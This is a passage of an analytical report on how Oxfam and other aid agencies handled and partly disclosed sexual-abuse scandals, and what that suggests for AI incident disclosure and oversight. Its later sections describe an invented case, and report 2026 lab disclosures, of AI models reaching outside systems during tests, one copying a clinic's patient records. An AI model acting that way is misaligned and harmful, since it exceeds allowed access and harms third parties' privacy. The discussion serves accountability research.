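Oxfam therefore acted quickly on what its senior employees reported but did much less about the possible victims. On 18 July, six days after the first staff report, it received an email said to be from a 13-year-old Haitian girl, and a second on 20 August. The writer said that two men who worked for Oxfam had beaten and used her, and that their boss had had sex with her 12-year-old friend. According to *Oxfam failed to act on reports its workers were raping girls* (Bulman, 2019), Oxfam suspected that the emails were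 not genuine, and nobody passed them to the police. Former trustees told the inquiry that they had not known about the emails. Oxfam's investigators wrote that they could not rule out that some of the prostitutes were under age.

### What Oxfam told outsiders in 2011

Oxfam's lawyers wrote to the Charity Commission on 25 August that nine employees had faced disciplinary procedures and that some had lost their jobs for gross misconduct, including "inappropriate sexual behaviour". They added that there had been "no allegations, or evidence, of any abuse of beneficiaries" (aid recipients). Four days later the Commission replied that it had "no regulatory concerns".

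The first email about the two girls came 38 days before the lawyers wrote, and the second came five days before. The lawyers may not have known about the emails, or Oxfam may have left them out because it doubted the allegations. But the emails contained allegations whether or not anyone had proved them.

The Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry and an Oxfam donor, learned less. In the passages Oxfam GB quotes from its final letter to DFID, it listed the offences as bringing Oxfam's name into disrepute, abuse of power and bullying. It assured the ministry that none of the misconduct involved beneficiaries or money meant for reconstruction.

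Oxfam gave the public much the same list. On 5 September, Oxfam (2011) announced that six staff had left after an investigation, adding that "None of these charges involved beneficiaries." It said the country director had resigned "taking managerial responsibility" for problems during his time in charge, but did not mention his own conduct. Lawyers had advised the charity against giving specifics. Journalists had little other information, and Civil Society's *Oxfam boss in Haiti stands down after staff misconduct* (2011) repeated the statement the next day without any indication that the case involved sex.

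The assurance about beneficiaries was also hard to support. By its own count, Oxfam reached up to 1.2 million people in Haiti in 2010, perhaps one Haitian in eight. Oxfam could not have known whether any of the women its staff had paid received its aid without first identifying them.

### The leak and the inquiry

This account stood for more than six years. In late 2017, after press reports about other safeguarding cases at Oxfam, the Charity Commission reviewed the charity's approach. That December, the Commission credited Oxfam in its case report with a "strong policy framework" for preventing sexual abuse, but also required the charity to carry out an action plan.

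On 9 February 2018 The Times published a story about Haiti based on a leaked copy of Oxfam's 2011 internal report (Civil Society, *Oxfam publishes internal report from 2011 about Haiti incidents*, 2018). The next day the Charity Commission (2018) said it would have handled the matter differently in 2011 if Oxfam had given it the full details. Within days it opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation, which lets it demand documents and answers. Oxfam then published a redacted version of the internal report.

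The Commission finished sixteen months later. On 7 June 2019 it issued an official warning for mismanagement, covering Haiti and the charity's oversight of safeguarding before 2018. On 10 June it issued a legal direction ordering the trustees, the unpaid board responsible for the charity, to submit an action plan by the end of the month.

### What the Commission found

The Charity Commission concluded that Oxfam's reports to donors and the regulator had not been "as full and frank" as they should have been, and that a wish to protect its reputation and donor relations had at times influenced what it disclosed. The Herald reports a more specific finding, that Oxfam withheld details from donors because it feared losing income.

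The Commission found no record of a cover-up. Oxfam reported the case and mentioned sexual misconduct to its regulator. But it used general words where precise ones would have damaged its reputation, and it emphasised money, where it had good news. An organisation can mislead people this way without anyone deciding to hide anything, so a search for written evidence of intent may well find nothing.

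Too much time had passed since the emails about the two girls for the Commission to establish whether children had been abused. It held that Oxfam should have tried harder to trace the sender and should have told the local police, because the girls would have been in danger if the emails were true. It also found that the 2011 investigators had concentrated on getting enough evidence to remove the suspects from Haiti and the charity. Once they had that evidence, they had little reason to look for victims.

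Oxfam appeared to treat senior staff more leniently than junior ones. The director, the most senior person in the case, negotiated his departure while others faced disciplinary hearings. Devex reports that Oxfam wanted to avoid disrupting the programme and damaging its reputation. When someone resigns quietly, their next employer gets no warning.

Oxfam's rules left room for staff to pay for sex. ITV News' *Oxfam 'mismanaged' sexual abuse claims in wake of Haiti earthquake* (2019) lists a finding that senior leaders in Haiti seem to have had discretion over whether to ban their staff from doing so. Oxfam had had a policy against sexual exploitation since January 2008, but according to Oxfam's timeline, the whole confederation adopted a single code of conduct, with an explicit promise not to exchange money or aid for sex, in October 2017.

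The Commission also found that Oxfam's safeguarding resources did not match the risks of its work between 2015 and 2017, and that as late as 2017 it had not delivered a promised increase, despite concerns from its own safeguarding staff. According to Oxfam's timeline, the safeguarding team reached four people, or 3.5 full-time posts, in January 2016 and stayed at that size until December 2017, when managers confirmed that it would grow to six. For comparison, *Oxfam GB Accountability Report 2012* (Saunders and Jestico, 2012) reports that the charity had 5,175 employees and more than 22,000 British volunteers at the time.

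The trustees could not see that staff were handling some cases badly, partly because of poor record keeping, of which the Commission was "extremely critical". In 2018 Oxfam told MPs that its safeguarding team produced quarterly reports of trends and anonymised statistics for a trustee committee to scrutinise. But such statistics don't show whether a closed case was investigated carefully. The board committees promised in the White House accord could have the same problem. Unless their members read some complete case files, they will have to trust whoever wrote the summaries.

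### Complaints that the sanction was too light, and too harsh

Oxfam accepted the findings. Its chair, Caroline Thomson, called them "very uncomfortable" and admitted that the 2011 investigation was flawed and that the charity should have been franker. According to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019), Thomson also said current policies would not allow the director to resign without a fuller investigation. Former leaders, replying separately through a law firm, said they had acted immediately in 2011 but recognised that their efforts then and later were insufficient.

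Some campaigners had wanted tougher action. The Commission banned no current or former trustee, and its warning carried no fine, though Oxfam had already agreed in February 2018 to stop bidding for British government money. Paula Donovan of the campaign group AIDS-Free World told Devex that the report would comfort both perpetrators and decision-makers because they remained anonymous. The Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC) expressed concern but kept Oxfam eligible for its appeals, according to DEC's *Oxfam*.

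*Rough Justice*, by Purkis and Kennedy, summarises a speech in which Andrew Purkis, a charity trustee, made the opposite complaint. He thought the inquiry was closer to a prosecution than a search for facts, and that the Commission had its own reputation to defend. In 2011 Oxfam had told the Commission about dismissals for sexual misconduct and invited it to ask for more detail, but the Commission had not asked.

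Purkis had reviewed Oxfam's governance as a paid consultant, so this is not a neutral view. But Purkis has a point about the events of 2011, because the Commission's own 2018 statement confirms that Oxfam had mentioned inappropriate sexual behaviour. One follow-up question might have led Oxfam to disclose the internal report. The campaigners are also right that a warning addressed to a charity has very little effect on the people who made the decisions.

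### Whether any voluntary scheme caught it

In the notes to its September 2011 statement, Oxfam said it had adopted the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative and the INGO Accountability Charter and was a member of the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership. Oxfam had also helped write the 1994 Code of Conduct and belonged to the DEC.

| Scheme | What it asked of Oxfam GB | Its part in the Haiti case |
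|---|---|---|
| 1994 Code of Conduct | To try to follow ten principles | None, as it had no inspectors or reports |
| Global Reporting Initiative | To report on a standard list of topics | None, as it set a format for reports |
| INGO Accountability Charter | A yearly report for an expert panel | The panel praised Oxfam's report in December 2011 |
| Humanitarian Accountability Partnership | To inform and involve affected people and run a complaint channel | No known action |
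| DEC | To account for its share of joint appeals | Oxfam did not report the case to it openly |

The INGO Accountability Charter's panel wrote to Oxfam's chief executive on 7 December 2011, three months after the public statement about Haiti. In its *INGO Charter review of GRI report 2011* (2011), the panel called Oxfam's report "very good" and its answers on the environment "best in class". The Charter's secretariat noted that the report covered all 28 recommended facts about Oxfam and all 18 recommended indicators.

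The report covered the year to March 2011, so the July allegations fell outside it. But the secretariat noticed that Oxfam had not explained how it assessed complaints or decided what to do about them. Oxfam's handling of complaints was the weakness that mattered in Haiti, but the reviewers treated the omission as missing information in a report.

Saunders and Jestico completed Oxfam's next report, which covered the year of the scandal. It opens with a statement in which the chief executive lists "challenges and failures": a fire at a recycling warehouse in Huddersfield, difficulty keeping up momentum on carbon reduction, and slow progress on urban food security and small-scale farming. The list omits the misconduct in Haiti. Oxfam is more candid elsewhere in the report, where it admits that it was weaker at setting up structured complaint mechanisms than at building relationships with communities.

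Meanwhile, the INGO Accountability Charter's panel was putting more emphasis on complaints. Its *April 2012 Round Feedback letter from Panel to Oxfam International* (2012), addressed to four other Oxfam organisations, reminded members that a complaints mechanism was now mandatory and asked for examples of policies in practice. The letter did not mention Haiti, although Oxfam had announced the dismissals nine months earlier.

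The Humanitarian Accountability Partnership had a stronger mechanism, since affected people could complain to it about a member. But a Haitian living in a camp would have had to know that an office in Geneva accepted complaints about Oxfam. Neither Oxfam's timeline nor the Commission's summary of findings mentions any action by the Partnership, though it may have raised the case privately.

As far as these records show, no voluntary scheme detected, investigated or sanctioned the conduct. Two senior employees reported it, and Oxfam investigated and dismissed people under its own rules. A leak of the internal report and coverage in The Times revealed what Oxfam had left out. The Charity Commission, which had missed the case when Oxfam first reported it, imposed the only formal sanction on the charity, nearly eight years after the events.

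The schemes may have made agencies better prepared, even if they weren't designed to catch individual offenders. Some of the agency staff whom Crack interviewed credited the Partnership and Sphere with Oxfam's complaint mechanisms. But if they were right, Oxfam had a mechanism and still disbelieved the emails purportedly from a girl in Haiti. Membership may even have done some harm, because Oxfam cited it as proof of integrity in a statement that left out what its staff had done.

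### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

Taken together, the dates of the emails and the letter of 25 August show that Oxfam denied having received allegations of a kind it had already received. The letter was reassuring if read alone, and the emails alone did not prove who had sent them. An inquiry has a major advantage here because it can put dated documents in order, while no questionnaire or published report would have revealed the contradiction.

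The Commission's two verdicts on Oxfam are a rough test of how much access to evidence matters. In December 2017, after reviewing policies and meeting managers, it found a strong policy framework. In June 2019, with legal powers and thousands of documents, it found mismanagement. Access may not explain the whole difference, because by then the Commission also had an angry public to satisfy and its own record to defend. But a charity with good policies can still handle cases badly, and a reviewer has to read the case files to find that out.

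The Haiti report is a good guide to how an organisation under pressure may disclose an incident, but it cannot show how common such failures are. Suppose ten agencies received similar allegations in 2011 and nine of them told their regulators everything. Nobody would have opened an inquiry into those nine, so a researcher who read only inquiry reports would conclude that agencies always hold something back. Alternatively, all ten might have held something back and only one case leaked. The Haiti report is consistent with both possibilities.

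### How an AI lab could disclose an incident in part

In this invented case, an AI lab tests a model on a practice computer network, but a setup error leaves the network connected to the internet. The model gets into a clinic's computers and copies patient records. An engineer at the lab reports it. The clinic has already written to the lab's public address about a strange intrusion, but a contractor has marked the message as spam.

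The lab investigates, fixes the error and publishes a three-sentence statement: "During internal testing, a model acted outside its intended scope. No customer data was affected. The company has strengthened its controls in line with the White House accord." All three sentences could be true, since the clinic is not a customer, but a reader would not learn that anyone had lost medical records.

| Oxfam, 2011 to 2018 | The lab in the invented case | Record that would expose the gap |
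|---|---|---|
| Announced "abuse of power and bullying" | Announces that a model acted outside its scope | The engineer's first report and the full log of the model's actions |
| Said that no charges involved beneficiaries | Says that no customer data was affected | A list of every outside system the model reached |
| Set aside emails about minors as not genuine | Filed the clinic's message as spam | A register of all outside reports, including rejected ones, with reasons |
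| Let the country director resign | Moves the manager who approved the test to another job | The approval record, and what happened to each person by rank |
| Had still not delivered promised safeguarding resources in 2017 | Promises more monitoring staff and does not hire them | Dated staffing requests, budgets and headcounts |
| Gave trustees anonymised statistics, by its own 2018 account | Gives the board committee a count of incidents | The committee's papers, set beside some complete case files |

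An outsider could become suspicious without seeing all these records. The register of rejected reports may be the most useful, because a company has the least reason to volunteer it and an auditor could check it by contacting a few of the senders. An auditor under the accord could ask for it in the first week, but the accord does not oblige a company to hand it over.

An AI lab's case should be easier to reconstruct in one respect, because a computer can record each action a model takes. Oxfam's investigators depended on witnesses, who could forget or give in to threats. But the records help only if the lab keeps them. Oxfam's 2011 internal report became important more than six years after Oxfam wrote it. A lab that deleted its logs after 90 days would have no logs left to leak or to give an inquiry.

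In 2011, Oxfam wrote to the regulator 44 days after the first staff report. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day reporting deadline, but a company may know little by then, and an official who reads a short, reassuring account may close the file, as the Charity Commission did. The state's emergency services office, which receives the reports, could avoid this by asking for the internal investigation report as soon as the company finishes it, and by asking each time whether anyone outside the company has complained.

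It would also help to punish labs more heavily for omitting incidents than for the incidents themselves. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their tests, which suggests that labs will report some embarrassing incidents without a leak. Outsiders cannot yet tell how complete those accounts are. If the companies that disclose the most suffer the most for it, they will probably disclose less next time.

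If AI incidents follow the pattern in Haiti, an employee or an injured outsider will learn of a serious incident before the accord's auditor does, and the company will disclose that something happened in terms its customers will accept. One case is weak support for a forecast, but the first part is also likely because employees are at the company every day, while auditors only visit. If an auditor found and reported a serious incident that the company's own staff had missed or kept quiet, that would be good evidence that the accord works better than the schemes Oxfam belonged to.

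## Whether reform lasted after each scandal

Aid workers in West Africa in 2002 and in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2020 faced allegations similar to those in Haiti. After each scandal, agencies and donors promised changes that a later inquiry could check.

### West Africa in 2002

In late 2001 a small team from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, and Save the Children UK spent 40 days in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone gathering information about sexual violence against refugee children. The 1,500 adults and children they consulted made allegations against 67 people from agencies responsible for protecting refugees. UNHCR and Save the Children UK's *Sexual Violence & Exploitation* (2002) describes staff trading food, plastic sheeting and ration cards for sex with girls under 18. Witnesses named more than 40 agencies, according to ENN's *Food aid for sex scandal in West Africa*.

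Refugees had no safe way to complain. Some gave written complaints to agency staff, who did not pass them on, and guards stopped others from reaching senior managers.

According to UN News' *UN agency reports extensive abuse of refugee children in West Africa* (2002), the team had not set out to investigate individuals and could not verify what it heard. UNHCR asked the UN's internal investigators, OIOS, to follow up, and they confirmed only a few cases. Abuse may have been rarer than the testimonies suggested, but witnesses who depended on an aid worker for food also had good reason not to repeat an accusation to an investigator.

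In October 2003, the UN issued new rules titled *Special measures for protection from sexual exploitation and sexual abuse*. They ban staff from having sex with anyone under 18, with a narrow exception for legal marriages, and from exchanging money, jobs or goods for sex. Staff must report suspicions about colleagues, including those at other agencies. Charities that work with the UN must agree in writing to the same standards, and the UN may end the arrangement if they fail to prevent abuse, investigate allegations or correct what went wrong.

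A charity that wanted to work with the UN therefore had a reason to follow the rules. But the rules made nobody responsible for checking on partners, and eight years later Oxfam's leaders in Haiti still seem to have been free to decide whether staff could pay for sex.

In July 2018 the International Development Committee, the group of British MPs that scrutinises aid spending, described a cycle in which the press exposes abuse, organisations respond with a flurry of action, and little sustained progress follows. The committee's examples included West Africa in 2002 and the UN peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic in 2014.

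### The promises of 2018

After The Times published its story about Haiti, Britain's aid ministry, DFID, held two safeguarding summits. At the larger one, in London in October 2018, 22 donors that together provided 90 per cent of global aid made commitments, according to the FCDO, which replaced DFID in 2020. They promised to support survivors and whistleblowers, reward changes in agencies' culture, adopt common standards, and help agencies build the capacity to meet them.

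DFID also tightened its own rules. It required the organisations it funded to have a complaints process and to report cases to the ministry. It also paid outside assessors to examine safeguarding at 31 partners.

A promise to plan a systematic audit of whistleblowing practices across the sector lapsed within two years. In March 2018 the government announced that organisations at the first summit had agreed to this, but DFID later told MPs that the summit had not agreed to any such audit. When the International Development Committee published *Progress on tackling the sexual exploitation and abuse of aid beneficiaries* (2021), nobody had carried out such an audit.

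### The Ebola response in Congo

The Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo began two months before the London summit and lasted until June 2020, so it tested the new promises almost at once. In February 2019 The Guardian reported that people had raised concerns about sexual exploitation at a meeting of aid agencies and health officials, but little seems to have happened afterwards. In September 2020 The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published accusations by 51 women against men working on the response in the city of Beni. Many said the men had demanded sex in exchange for a job. Most of the men they identified worked for the World Health Organization (WHO), and others had links to charities that included World Vision and Oxfam.

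Agencies in Beni had set up hotlines, mailboxes and email addresses for complaints. UNICEF counted 22 such mechanisms. A journalist who worked on the story told MPs that none of the women the reporters spoke to had known about them.

WHO's director-general responded by setting up an inquiry. The Independent Commission (2021) interviewed 75 alleged victims and identified 83 alleged perpetrators, 21 of whom it could confirm as WHO employees. It recorded nine allegations of rape.

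The commission judged WHO's rules adequate. A policy from March 2017 already required training, background checks and prompt investigation. But WHO did not hold the response's first training on sexual exploitation until November 2019, fifteen months into the outbreak, and reached 371 of about 2,800 personnel, or 13 per cent. It hired many local workers without checking their records. The nine staff members who served as contacts on sexual exploitation also had other duties.

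WHO mishandled one early warning. In April 2019 a woman went to its office in Beni and said that a doctor working on the response had made her pregnant, which he denied. Headquarters did not investigate. Officials argued that she was not a "beneficiary", a term Oxfam had also relied on in its 2011 letter, and that she had not made a complaint. The commission found that the policy allowed WHO to investigate whether or not the victim was a beneficiary, and that her visit should have counted as a report.

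The director-general appointed WHO's commission and was also one of the people it questioned, which was an obvious weakness. The commission found no grounds to hold him personally responsible. But it criticised other senior officials by name, and WHO gave it more than 598,000 documents, so there is little reason to dismiss it as a whitewash. However, WHO cooperated voluntarily, and it afterwards announced a response plan led by a team in the director-general's own office.

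### Oxfam's hundred actions

Oxfam had much less choice. Under the legal direction of June 2019, the Charity Commission approved an action plan and supervised the charity while it carried the plan out. The Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) reports that Oxfam had to complete 100 actions, and that the Commission approved both the consultancy that would check them, GCPS Consulting, and its methods. GCPS read nearly 3,500 documents.

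By September 2020 Oxfam had completed 69 actions. Another 25 needed more work despite serious effort, and Oxfam had only partly met four. The assessment left out two that Oxfam GB could not complete alone, because they required changing a code that belonged to the whole Oxfam confederation.

| Area | Fully completed | Total actions |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | 6 | 6 |
| Governance | 6 | 7 |
| Recruitment and performance | 12 | 14 |
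| Handling cases | 17 | 26 |
| Training and staffing | 15 | 26 |
| Reporting serious incidents to the regulator | 4 | 7 |

Oxfam did worse on handling and reporting cases than on governance or recruitment. GCPS also found three serious incidents between June 2019 and March 2020 that Oxfam should have reported to the Charity Commission but had not. Oxfam blamed human error during a change of procedures, and the Commission accepted this explanation. But Oxfam failed to report the incidents while it was under close supervision and had strong reason to report properly.

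Oxfam had made changes that outsiders could verify. It tripled its safeguarding budget and hired a safeguarding director with a direct line to the chief executive and the chair of trustees. According to Oxfam's *Charity Commission Report*, it also introduced mandatory training for 10,000 employees and placed a safeguarding contact in every country where it works. The Charity Commission ended its supervision on 25 February 2021, after 20 months.

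About five weeks later The Times reported that Oxfam had suspended two employees in the Democratic Republic of Congo during an investigation into alleged sexual exploitation and bullying. The British government, which had only recently let Oxfam resume bidding for new aid money, suspended it from bidding again.

This does not prove that the reforms had failed. Oxfam had commissioned the outside investigation the previous November, months before the press coverage, whereas in 2011 it had set aside emails about two girls. But the timing does show the limits of the regulator's assessment. It measured whether Oxfam had completed its actions, and a charity can complete nearly all of them and still employ people who abuse their power.

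### Why more reported cases can be good news

The number of safeguarding cases that organisations reported to DFID rose from 73 in 2017–18 to 260 the next year and 452 the year after. A reader might conclude that abuse had increased sixfold. But the number of reported cases depends on two things:

**reported cases = incidents × share of incidents reported**

Suppose an agency has 1,000 incidents of abuse in a year and learns of 5 per cent of them, so it records 50 cases. The next year it improves its training and sets up a complaint channel that people trust. Incidents fall to 800, and the agency learns of 20 per cent of them. It now records 160 cases, more than three times as many, although abuse has fallen by a fifth.

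WHO's case numbers, by contrast, made its record look better than it was. The commission found a "total absence" of reports at the institutional level during a response in which it later identified 83 alleged perpetrators.

DFID's figures probably rose mainly because it had started to require reports. About 60 per cent of the 452 cases, or roughly 270, concerned sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment. MPs heard that reporting had improved mostly among aid workers and little among aid recipients, so the figures are better evidence about staff than about people in camps.

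But officials can use this argument to present any change in the number of reports as good news. The FCDO received 140 reports of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment in the year to August 2022, about half the earlier figure, and said this showed confidence in its reporting system. It also strongly suspected that abuse remained widely under-reported. Britain had cut its aid budget in the meantime, which could explain some of the fall. If officials treat both rises and falls as signs of confidence, the numbers cannot show whether a reform is working. An organisation should say in advance which change it expects, and compare its case numbers with a measure that doesn't depend on complaints, such as an anonymous survey.

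### Better procedures, unknown results

The MPs' reports allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2018 the committee found that organisations investigated abuse badly and often cared more about their reputations than about stopping it. In January 2021 it found more training, more specialist staff and stronger whistleblowing policies. But witnesses said organisations were still reluctant to investigate thoroughly, and 73 per cent of people who answered the committee's survey thought the abuse of aid recipients was still a problem. The respondents had experience of the sector, but they chose to take part, so the percentage may not represent aid workers in general.

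The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid and reports to Parliament, reached a similar verdict in February 2022. *The UK's approach to safeguarding in the humanitarian sector* gave the government amber/red, the second-lowest of ICAI's four scores. ICAI praised British leadership after the summit and found that tougher standards had made staff more aware of abuse, but it found no body of evidence showing that the measures had reduced abuse in humanitarian crises.

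Donors are partly to blame for the lack of evidence. ICAI found that the FCDO's case system made it hard to separate reports of abuse against aid recipients from the many other kinds of case it handled, so the FCDO could not easily tell whether it was helping the people the reforms were for. The FCDO changed the system after ICAI raised the problem.

A year later, ICAI (2023) judged the government's response adequate overall but inadequate in two areas. The FCDO had funded research into how common abuse was, although less was known about which measures prevent it. It had also done too little to ensure that agencies screen locally hired staff, who make up most of the workforce. There was not yet evidence that international schemes to stop agencies rehiring abusers, including the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, reached these workers. ICAI also found that Project Soteria, which links aid agencies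 with police through INTERPOL, had not yet made a large-scale difference. Wright (2026), who works for the project, now describes it as operational in *How INTERPOL and the aid sector are working together*.

### What the press, donors and regulators each achieved

Journalists prompted the reforms of 2018 and the WHO inquiry, but they could not ensure that anyone completed the work. The Guardian's report of February 2019 was not enough to prompt similar action.

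Donors changed how agencies behaved across the sector, because they could attach conditions to grants. In February 2018 Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new government money until DFID was satisfied with its standards, and the agreement was still in force sixteen months later (DFID, 2019). But if an agency loses funding after it starts investigating an allegation, other agencies may conclude that it is safer not to investigate. ICAI warned that strict reporting rules and sanctions could have harmful side effects and needed careful handling.

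The Charity Commission had the most specific effect. It turned general promises into a list with deadlines and did not rely on Oxfam's own claim that the work was done.

Voluntary schemes seem to have done the least on their own. Oxfam had belonged to several for years but was still short of safeguarding staff in late 2017, and it tripled its safeguarding budget only after the scandal. The schemes did produce standards that others could enforce, so each donor didn't have to write its own. Many donors now ask for an audit against the Core Humanitarian Standard.

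Oxfam's press coverage, inquiry and loss of funding all came within weeks of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. WHO is a useful comparison because it had detailed rules and faced the same press, but no outside regulator could order it to hand over documents or complete a plan.

### Aid cuts and the loss of safeguarding staff

Humanitarian funding fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Refugees International's *A Generational Collapse* (2026). Safeguarding, as an overhead, has suffered. In a survey by Bond, the network of British development charities, 45 per cent of responding members said aid cuts had affected their safeguarding budgets in the past year, up from 20 per cent in 2024. Bond's *How are reduced aid budgets impacting our abilities to keep people safe?* (2025) reports that 40 per cent had less than one full-time safeguarding post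 and that staffing appeared to be falling back to pre-2018 levels.

In the same survey, though, 85 per cent said their organisation had made progress on safeguarding in the past year, often by improving policies or involving managers more. But most respondents worked in safeguarding, so they were partly assessing their own work. Only 35 per cent said reported incidents had risen, which worried Bond because it thinks most organisations still hear about too few incidents.

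The need for protection is growing at the same time. Two studies by UNHCR and Oxford University, covering Bangladesh and Ethiopia, found that funding cuts expose refugees to more trafficking and exploitation (Global Issues' *Funding cuts raise risks of trafficking and exploitation for refugee children* (2026)). The studies did not measure abuse by aid workers specifically, but the West African testimonies of 2002 suggested that families who lose their rations are also easier for aid workers to exploit.

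Agencies have kept their policies through the cuts more than they have kept the staff who apply them, because an agency can save a salary by adding safeguarding to a human resources manager's duties but saves nothing by deleting a policy. AI companies could make similar cuts to the internal teams they promised at the White House. The accord sets no minimum team size, so a company short of money, or of engineers for its next product, could keep the team's name and halve its staff without breaking its promise.

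### The AI incidents of 2026 and what followed

AI companies went through the first stages of this cycle in a few months. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, and Anthropic had disclosed another case by 10 September. The six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September.

As with the case numbers, a company that discloses four incidents is not necessarily more careless than one that discloses none, because the second may have weaker monitoring or may have withheld what it found.

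In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was investigating possible violations of consumer law and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The accord did not prompt the probe, which began in the summer but became public only after the accord. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

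At least in the United States, an outside body can therefore compel AI companies to produce documents. The European Commission can also demand information from them under the EU's AI Act. It is less clear whether anyone will follow up as the Charity Commission did.

| | Oxfam after Haiti | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the public learned of the incidents | A leak, more than six years later | The companies' own disclosures |
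| Who could demand evidence | The Charity Commission | The FTC, among others |
| Order to make changes | A legal direction, leading to 100 actions | None reported so far |
| Who checks the changes | An assessor the regulator approved | Auditors the companies hire |

The FTC could fill the last two rows. When it settles a case, it often obtains an order that lasts 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking the terms. The example shows that the agency can impose a serious penalty years after a settlement, but also that a company can undergo years of outside assessments and still be accused of breaking the order.

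The FTC's remit covers AI safety only in part. It polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act if a company advertised safeguards it did not have. It would have a harder case against a company that told the truth about weak safeguards. The president also appoints the FTC's leaders, and Mascellino reports that Trump has said AI companies should police themselves. A future FTC chair could drop the probe or settle it without asking for changes to testing.

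If AI follows the aid sector's pattern, the companies will have better procedures on paper by 2028, but nobody will be able to show that incidents have become rarer. An FTC order with specific actions, deadlines and an agency-approved assessor would make a better outcome more likely. The assessor should also talk to the organisations whose systems the models entered, and ask when the company told them and whether they had known whom to contact. Journalists asked the women in Beni a similar question, and learned more from the answers than UNICEF could have learned by counting its 22 complaint mechanisms.

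## Whistleblower cases and the protection of staff who report

Staff usually know about a problem before any auditor or regulator does. Oxfam, for example, learned of the misconduct in Haiti from its own senior employees. Records of whistleblowing cases show whom staff told and how long managers took to act. These records over-represent failures, as official inquiries do.

### Helen Evans at Oxfam

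Oxfam appointed Helen Evans as head of safeguarding in 2012, after the Haiti case. She later told British MPs that 1.4 full-time posts covered safeguarding while five covered fraud, according to the transcript in the International Development Committee's *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector* (2018).

Under Evans's strategy, staff in each country office elected a trusted colleague as their safeguarding contact. She also gave out confidential surveys whenever she trained staff, and the answers pointed to much more abuse than the formal reports did. Those reports rose from 12 in her first year to 19 and then 39, which Evans attributed to more people coming forward. Her counterparts at other agencies told her that their leaders received only a couple of reports a year and so saw no reason to spend money on safeguarding. Such an agency gets few reports because it has few safeguarding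 staff, then cites the low number as a reason not to hire more.

In December 2014 Evans gave the leadership team a report raising concerns about abuse in three African country programmes. Mark Goldring, Oxfam's chief executive at the time, told the International Development Committee, as recorded in *Sexual exploitation in the aid sector* (2018), that he had sent her to the programmes director, who followed up with visits to the countries, but that the leadership team never held the discussion she wanted. Goldring said Oxfam added staff and training during 2015, and conceded that it had not taken her warning about an overstretched team seriously enough.

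Evans left in 2015 and took her concerns outside the organisation. Civil Society quotes an opposition politician, Kate Osamor, asking why the Charity Commission and government departments had not acted on warnings Evans gave in June and August of that year. Evans told MPs that the Commission did not interview her or ask her any questions. She returned to the Commission in late 2017, after The Times had written about safeguarding at Oxfam, and this time well-prepared investigators met her.

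Evans spoke publicly in February 2018, days after the Haiti story broke (Dearden, 2018). In June 2019, four and a half years after her report to the leadership team, the Charity Commission found that Oxfam had failed to heed warnings from its own staff, and thanked the whistleblowers. By then Oxfam had agreed to the larger safeguarding team that Evans said she had asked for in 2015.

Oxfam also asked anyone with a complaint, old or new, to come forward. Within two weeks of the Haiti story it had received 26 reports, 16 of them from its international programmes. Winnie Byanyima, who ran Oxfam International, said some of the people who came forward had been afraid or had not expected justice.

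### Complaints about a chief executive at Save the Children UK

The complaints at Save the Children UK were about harassment of staff, not aid recipients. They were hard to handle because the accused man, the chief executive, outranked every manager who might have investigated him.

The Charity Commission's *Statement of the Results of an Inquiry*, published in March 2020, reports that on 13 January 2012 a woman told the human resources (HR) department about the chief executive's behaviour towards her. Four days later the chair of trustees spoke to him, and he agreed to write her an apology. Nobody investigated, and most of the trustees never heard about it. In March 2015 two more women complained. HR arranged a meeting five days after the second complaint, and the chief executive apologised again, but nobody investigated these complaints either.

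All three women had chosen the informal route, two because they wanted to keep a good working relationship with him. But HR had not explained that the charity could start disciplinary proceedings without a formal complaint. The quick replies looked responsive, but they also ensured that no one established what had happened.

The first woman learned of the later complaints in August 2015 and complained again. This time the trustees met within a day or so and hired a law firm, Lewis Silkin, to examine how the charity had handled all three cases. The firm found that HR had breached the charity's own disciplinary policies. The chief executive resigned on 17 October, five days after the chair received the report. When a recruiter later asked about him, the incoming chair praised his technical skills and did not mention the complaints. The Commission noted that the charity could have said little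 even in a formal reference, because it had never made a formal finding.

In September 2015, Save the Children UK told the Charity Commission, its regulator, about a grievance involving a "different senior staff member" but did not say he was the chief executive. The Commission learned this from the press two months later, according to its *Save the Children UK let down complainants and public*. The Commission opened its inquiry only in April 2018, after whistleblowers had drawn attention to the allegations (Worley, 2020).

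The inquiry took nearly two years and found mismanagement in the failure to tell the full board in March 2015 and in the omission from the report to the regulator. It found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to hide the complaints, and it praised the trustees' response in August 2015. Civil Society's *Save the Children ‘mismanaged’ complaints about ex-CEO, says regulator* (2020) notes that the Commission took no formal action against the charity.

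### Anders Kompass at the United Nations

In spring 2014, allegations emerged that French soldiers had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. The soldiers were not under UN command, so France was the authority that could prosecute them. That summer Anders Kompass, director of field operations at the UN human rights office, gave the French authorities a confidential UN report on the allegations.

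French investigators started asking questions within days. The UN suspended Kompass in April 2015. According to Fox News, UN officials accused him of breaking the rules by leaving the children's names in the report. That objection deserves some weight because a leaked name can put a child in danger, but the UN could have sent the French a safer version itself and had not done so.

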